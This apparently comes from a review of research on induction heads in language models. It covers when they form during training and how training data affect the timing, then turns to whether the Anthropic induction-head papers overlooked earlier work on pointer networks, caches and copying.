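Here L is the sequence length, **1** is a matrix of ones that stands for attending equally to everything, and G\* stands for attending only to the previous token. The theory gives the most probable mixture after a given number of training sequences.

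Ordinary softmax attention has two competing solutions, nearly uniform attention and attention to the previous token. The first is more probable up to about 300 sequences, and the second is more probable after that. The best solution jumps from one to the other without passing through mixtures of the two, which physicists call a first-order transition, like water freezing. With linear attention, the network first learns to attend to everything equally and then gradually shifts to the previous token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed this difference by training actual networks.

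The theory adds to the explanation from Singh and colleagues, whose main experiments isolated matching and copying but not the previous-token part. It also predicts a less sudden change in linear-attention models. But it covers only half of the circuit, and its network receives the previous token as an explicit target, which no language model does. The change it describes depends on the amount of data, and the theory doesn't predict how long training takes to reach the better solution.

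Uniform attention corresponds to a cache of single words, and attention to a specific position lets a model count pairs, as IBM's cache did. Lavie and colleagues note that two-layer transformers trained on random sequences go through the same stages, first using no context, then the frequencies of single tokens, and finally the frequencies of pairs.

### How training data affect the timing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, still presents the abrupt appearance of induction heads as established. Newer experiments also show the heads forming early, but suggest that the timing is less universal.

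In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which passages of training text produce the heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measure would change if a passage z counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

L(z) is the loss on the passage, f measures how well the head does induction, and θ contains only the weights of that head. H describes the curvature of the loss. A passage has a large influence if training on it moves the head's weights in a direction that strongly affects f.

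The most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and meaningless strings like "Aczg" repeated many times. The researchers then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out up to 10% of the passages, chosen for their influence, delayed the heads, and duplicating those passages made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random passages had little effect.

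All the models ended up with similar head scores, so the chosen passages affect when the heads form more than whether they do. The influential passages were also spread evenly through the training text. When the model learned from only a random 5% of the passages, its induction score still rose noticeably. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads build up steadily as training tokens accumulate. This is compatible with a sudden change, because in the toy model a constant incentive also leads to slow and then very fast progress.

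In these experiments, in-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. The researchers regard this as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but that is less certain. Repetitive passages could teach a model other ways to use its context, and Sabry and Belz found that extra training on copying made hardly any difference to few-shot accuracy.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters at ten points in training. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as an average other position. The table shows when at least three heads had reached this level:

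| Model | Training data | Tokens | Weight updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | by 6 billion | 3,000 |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | by 23 billion | 11,000 |
| OLMoE | DCLM | by 20 billion | 5,000 |

The data don't show that the heads form three to four times later on DCLM, a collection of web text, than on the Pile. The earliest available version of OLMoE had already trained on 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed long before that, and OLMo had its first induction heads by about 10 billion. OLMoE also processes twice as many tokens per update as Pythia. Measured in updates, the upper limit for when its heads formed is 5,000, which is close to the end of the 2022 window.

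The checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the change was. Pythia's strongest induction head gave the right token 3.9 times the average attention after 1.1 billion training tokens and 172 times after 6.3 billion, with no measurement in between. The head's output had changed earlier, with its effective number of independent directions rising from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. An early change like this, not visible in the attention scores, would be expected if the circuit's parts develop before they work together.

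Xu also found that the set of induction heads keeps changing after it forms. Of all the heads that counted as induction heads either when the first ones passed the test or in the finished model, only about a third did so at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the average attention to 3 times and 1 times, while other heads took over. OLMo gained induction heads without losing any. These changes support the third caution from 2022, that the mechanism behind in-context learning can change after the window has closed.

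## What the induction-head papers cited, and the charge of rediscovery

Before 2021, other researchers had described much of the behaviour of induction heads and several parts of the circuit. The Anthropic researchers discussed earlier studies of attention heads in both papers, but the reference list of the 2022 paper contains nothing on pointers, copying networks, caches or associative recall.

### Credits in the 2021 paper

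Elhage and colleagues described their work as following earlier research on attention heads, which they traced to visualisations by Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer. They said their work differed mainly in its goal, which was to explain the mechanism end to end. They also mentioned that they had studied only toy models, and that these predict the next token, unlike BERT.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed little originality for its mathematics. It noted that Dong and colleagues had already broken transformers down into paths through successive heads, and that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the weighting of attention by the length of the value vector. It also cited work on heads similar to the previous-token head in vision models, where Cordonnier and colleagues had found that heads often attend to a fixed relative position in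 the image.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) presents induction heads as a discovery, which its statement of contributions credits to Chris Olah. Its discussion of related work has nine headings, and none is about networks that copy, cache or store what they read. Headings alone can't establish an omission, but the 2022 paper, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", provides firmer evidence of one.

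### The 2022 reference list

Olsson and colleagues cite 51 works. The table shows which of the main precedents are among them:

| Earlier work | In the 2022 list? |
| --- | --- |
| Attention-head studies led by Voita, Clark and Htut | Yes |
| Vig's paper on his display tool | Yes |
| Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2 | No |
| Kovaleva and colleagues' study of BERT | No |
| Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model with attention | Yes |
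| Pointer networks, CopyNet and the pointer-generator | No |
| Cache language models, the pointer sentinel mixture and kNN-LM | No |
| Neural Turing Machines and fast weights | No |

Olsson and colleagues refer readers to the 2021 paper for the comparison with attention-head studies, and this may explain the gaps in that part of their reference list. The omission of Vig and Belinkov's study is still unfortunate, because it reported what was almost certainly an induction head. The Vig paper that is on the list is about visualizing attention.

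Lack of space doesn't explain why the reference list omits work on copying, since it includes three papers comparing artificial networks with the brain's visual system and four on the geometry of the loss surface. The paper also discusses results that were awkward for it, such as Xie and colleagues' finding that LSTMs outperformed transformers on artificial data designed to isolate a theoretical model of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suspected that transformers' strengths didn't help on this data.

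Olsson and colleagues described previous-token heads as widely accepted, citing Voita and colleagues and Clark and colleagues. They did so while discussing universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Earlier attention-head studies had implicitly assumed that the same attention patterns recur across models, and Olsson and colleagues said their analysis of the QK and OV circuits extends this from patterns to mechanisms. They therefore treated one half of the induction circuit as known and claimed to have added an account of how the two halves work together.

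### A near miss in translation and speech

The 2022 paper comes closest to the copying literature in a short passage on translation and speech recognition. Olsson and colleagues mentioned the attention in Bahdanau's translation model and in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, a 2015 speech-recognition model that attends to the stretch of audio it is about to transcribe. They said that these patterns seem somewhat similar to their translation head in retrospect, but that they knew of nothing quite so general in earlier work.

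They also explained why the similarity is easy to miss. Suppose a decoder has written "le", is about to write "chat", and attends to "cat" in the English sentence. Researchers usually label that row of the attention plot with the output, "chat", so the plot seems to show a word aligned with its translation. If they labelled it with the decoder's latest input, "le", the plot would show the fuzzy induction pattern, with "le" attending to the word after "the".

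The same relabelling works even better for a summariser that copies. When it has written "Zor" and is about to copy "Blick", the usual plot shows "Blick" attending to "Blick". If the plot is labelled by input instead, it shows "Zor" attending to the word after the earlier "Zor", which is exactly the induction pattern. Olsson and colleagues cited the work that introduced attention and made an observation that fits pointer models very well, but they did not mention those models, which had already turned attention into a copying mechanism.

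### The wider charge of rediscovery

Both Anthropic papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe accuse the field of often reinventing the methods of natural language processing (NLP) and rediscovering its findings. Both know the older work first-hand, since Wiegreffe co-wrote "Attention is not not Explanation" and Saphra co-wrote the BERT study of sudden drops in the loss.

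Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the problem as a historical accident. NLP researchers had been analysing language models since about 2016. They held their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their main conference gave it its own track in 2020. That same year, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe say he has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Those methods were facing growing criticism at the time.

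The new approach was a departure from earlier work in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying attention patterns, individual neurons and internal representations. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had little contact with them. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability results mostly appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and rarely in academic venues. Some people concerned about AI risk argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing.

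This history may help explain the gaps in the 2022 reference list. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" invited outside comments from researchers who were also investigating induction heads. The two published comments, from Redwood Research and Tom Lieberum, are both replications. A reviewer who had worked on summarisation or speech recognition would have been more likely to ask about pointers and caches.

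Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of mistaken credit is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Neel Nanda's guide to the field attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, but groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had each applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also collected complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing, the practice of training a small classifier to read information from a model's internal vectors. Yonatan Belinkov, Vig's co-author on the GPT-2 study, complained that a 2023 paper on interpreting and controlling models through their representations ignored five years of earlier work. Yoav Artzi, who later co-wrote the copy-paste paper, said that an ability attributed to new language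 models was probably already present in older word vectors.

None of these complaints is about induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the induction-head work with going beyond earlier studies, because it explained how pairs of heads interact. Their history covers earlier research on interpreting models and does not discuss pointer networks or caches. The closest precedents for the behaviour of induction heads come from people who were building models, so someone could have read all the earlier work on attention heads without coming across CopyNet.

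A different objection is to the claim that induction heads give an end-to-end account. Some researchers want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the whole causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only one component. A full explanation of why a model continues "ABABA" with "B" would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting it.

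The objection is weaker for the toy models of 2021. Prefix matching needs no separate step to recognise a pattern, and in a model without MLP layers the second-layer head's output goes directly into the logits. In a large model, later layers can change the head's output, so the account is much less complete.

### Casper's critique and the replies

Stephen Casper, a co-author of a 2022 survey of interpretability research, made a similar charge at length in early 2023. He wrote that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety were too isolated and had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. Work from that community made up a significant part of only four of the survey's 21 methods sections. He had also often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading.

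Casper's most detailed example is about terminology. Olah's group used "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and "superposition" for a related idea about how networks store features. Casper argued that other researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement". A 2016 paper on word vectors had also used "polysemous" and "superposition". Casper thought the separate vocabularies had helped keep two groups of researchers apart.

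Induction heads are not among his examples. He did criticise both induction-head papers in another post, but for showing little practical value for engineers. He found the evidence for the proposed mechanisms fairly compelling, and thanked Nanda for correcting his mistake about the 2022 paper's arguments.

One reader replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the cases. Another argued that groups often work on the same idea under different names, that this can be useful, and that with hindsight one can find precedents for almost any paper. This reader thought that to make the charge convincing, one would have to show that someone had claimed a result as new when it was already in a specific earlier paper. Casper answered that the isolation had led to confusion and redundant work, so his complaint wasn't just about citations.

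A missing citation doesn't always mean that researchers were unaware of earlier work. A reader pointed out that causal scrubbing, the method Redwood had tested on induction heads, seemed close to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. Someone evidently on the team replied that they had known that work well and considered their own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

### How the charge applies to induction heads

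No published complaint seems to accuse the induction-head papers by name of rediscovering pointers, caches or associative recall, though someone may have done so in a talk or on social media. The accusation could mean that the papers left out a precedent, renamed it, or found a known function somewhere new, and whether it would be fair depends on which is meant.

The 2022 paper left out relevant precedents. IBM's cache had used the same rule to predict text, and CopyNet had learned something very close to it. The omission also weakened the paper's argument. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that transformers may do a cache's job with their own attention, and citing them would have supported the idea that ordinary transformers contain a copying mechanism. Citing the large gains from caches in LSTMs would also have given readers some idea of how much copying can lower the loss.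 It is unclear from either paper whether the authors knew this work.

The charge of renaming is harder to establish, because nobody had previously named attention heads of this kind. Olsson and colleagues took the name from inductive reasoning, in which one expects B to follow A again because it did before. Earlier researchers had called the behaviour copying, caching or associative recall, depending on the model, but none of these terms covers the whole rule.

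The new name caused some confusion later, when Fu and colleagues and the Stanford group applied it more loosely. It also makes the older work harder to find, since a search for "induction head" won't lead to papers from before 2021. Elhage and colleagues openly introduced another name, "residual stream", for vectors that others often called embeddings. They gave their reasons and traced the underlying design to highway networks and LSTMs.

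The induction-head work is best described as finding a known function in a new place. The designers of pointers and caches had built copying into their networks, while the Anthropic researchers found that ordinary attention heads had learned to copy without a special module. By the standard that Casper's critic proposed, the Anthropic researchers' claim to have discovered a type of attention head and worked out its circuit largely holds up. Vig and Belinkov had already reported what was almost certainly one such head, but they hadn't identified the rule it follows or connected it to a previous-token head. The Anthropic researchers didn't claim to have discovered the rule itself, and such a claim would have been wrong.

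### Papers that draw on both traditions

Researchers who design new architectures were among the first to combine the two lines of work. In December 2022, nine months after the second Anthropic paper, Fu and colleagues tested their models on both an "induction head" task and associative recall. The clearest recent case is a 2026 paper by Godey and Artzi, who compared their copy module with the gates of earlier pointer models and counted the induction heads that remained.

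Other recent papers come from mixed groups of authors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier research on in-context copying with showing that induction heads exist. Its co-authors include Byron Wallace, who helped start the debate over attention as explanation in 2019. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), which seems to be the conference version of the Hapax study, appeared at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Such co-authors and venues don't guarantee that a paper cites the older copying models, but they make it more likely that someone who knows those models will read it before publication.
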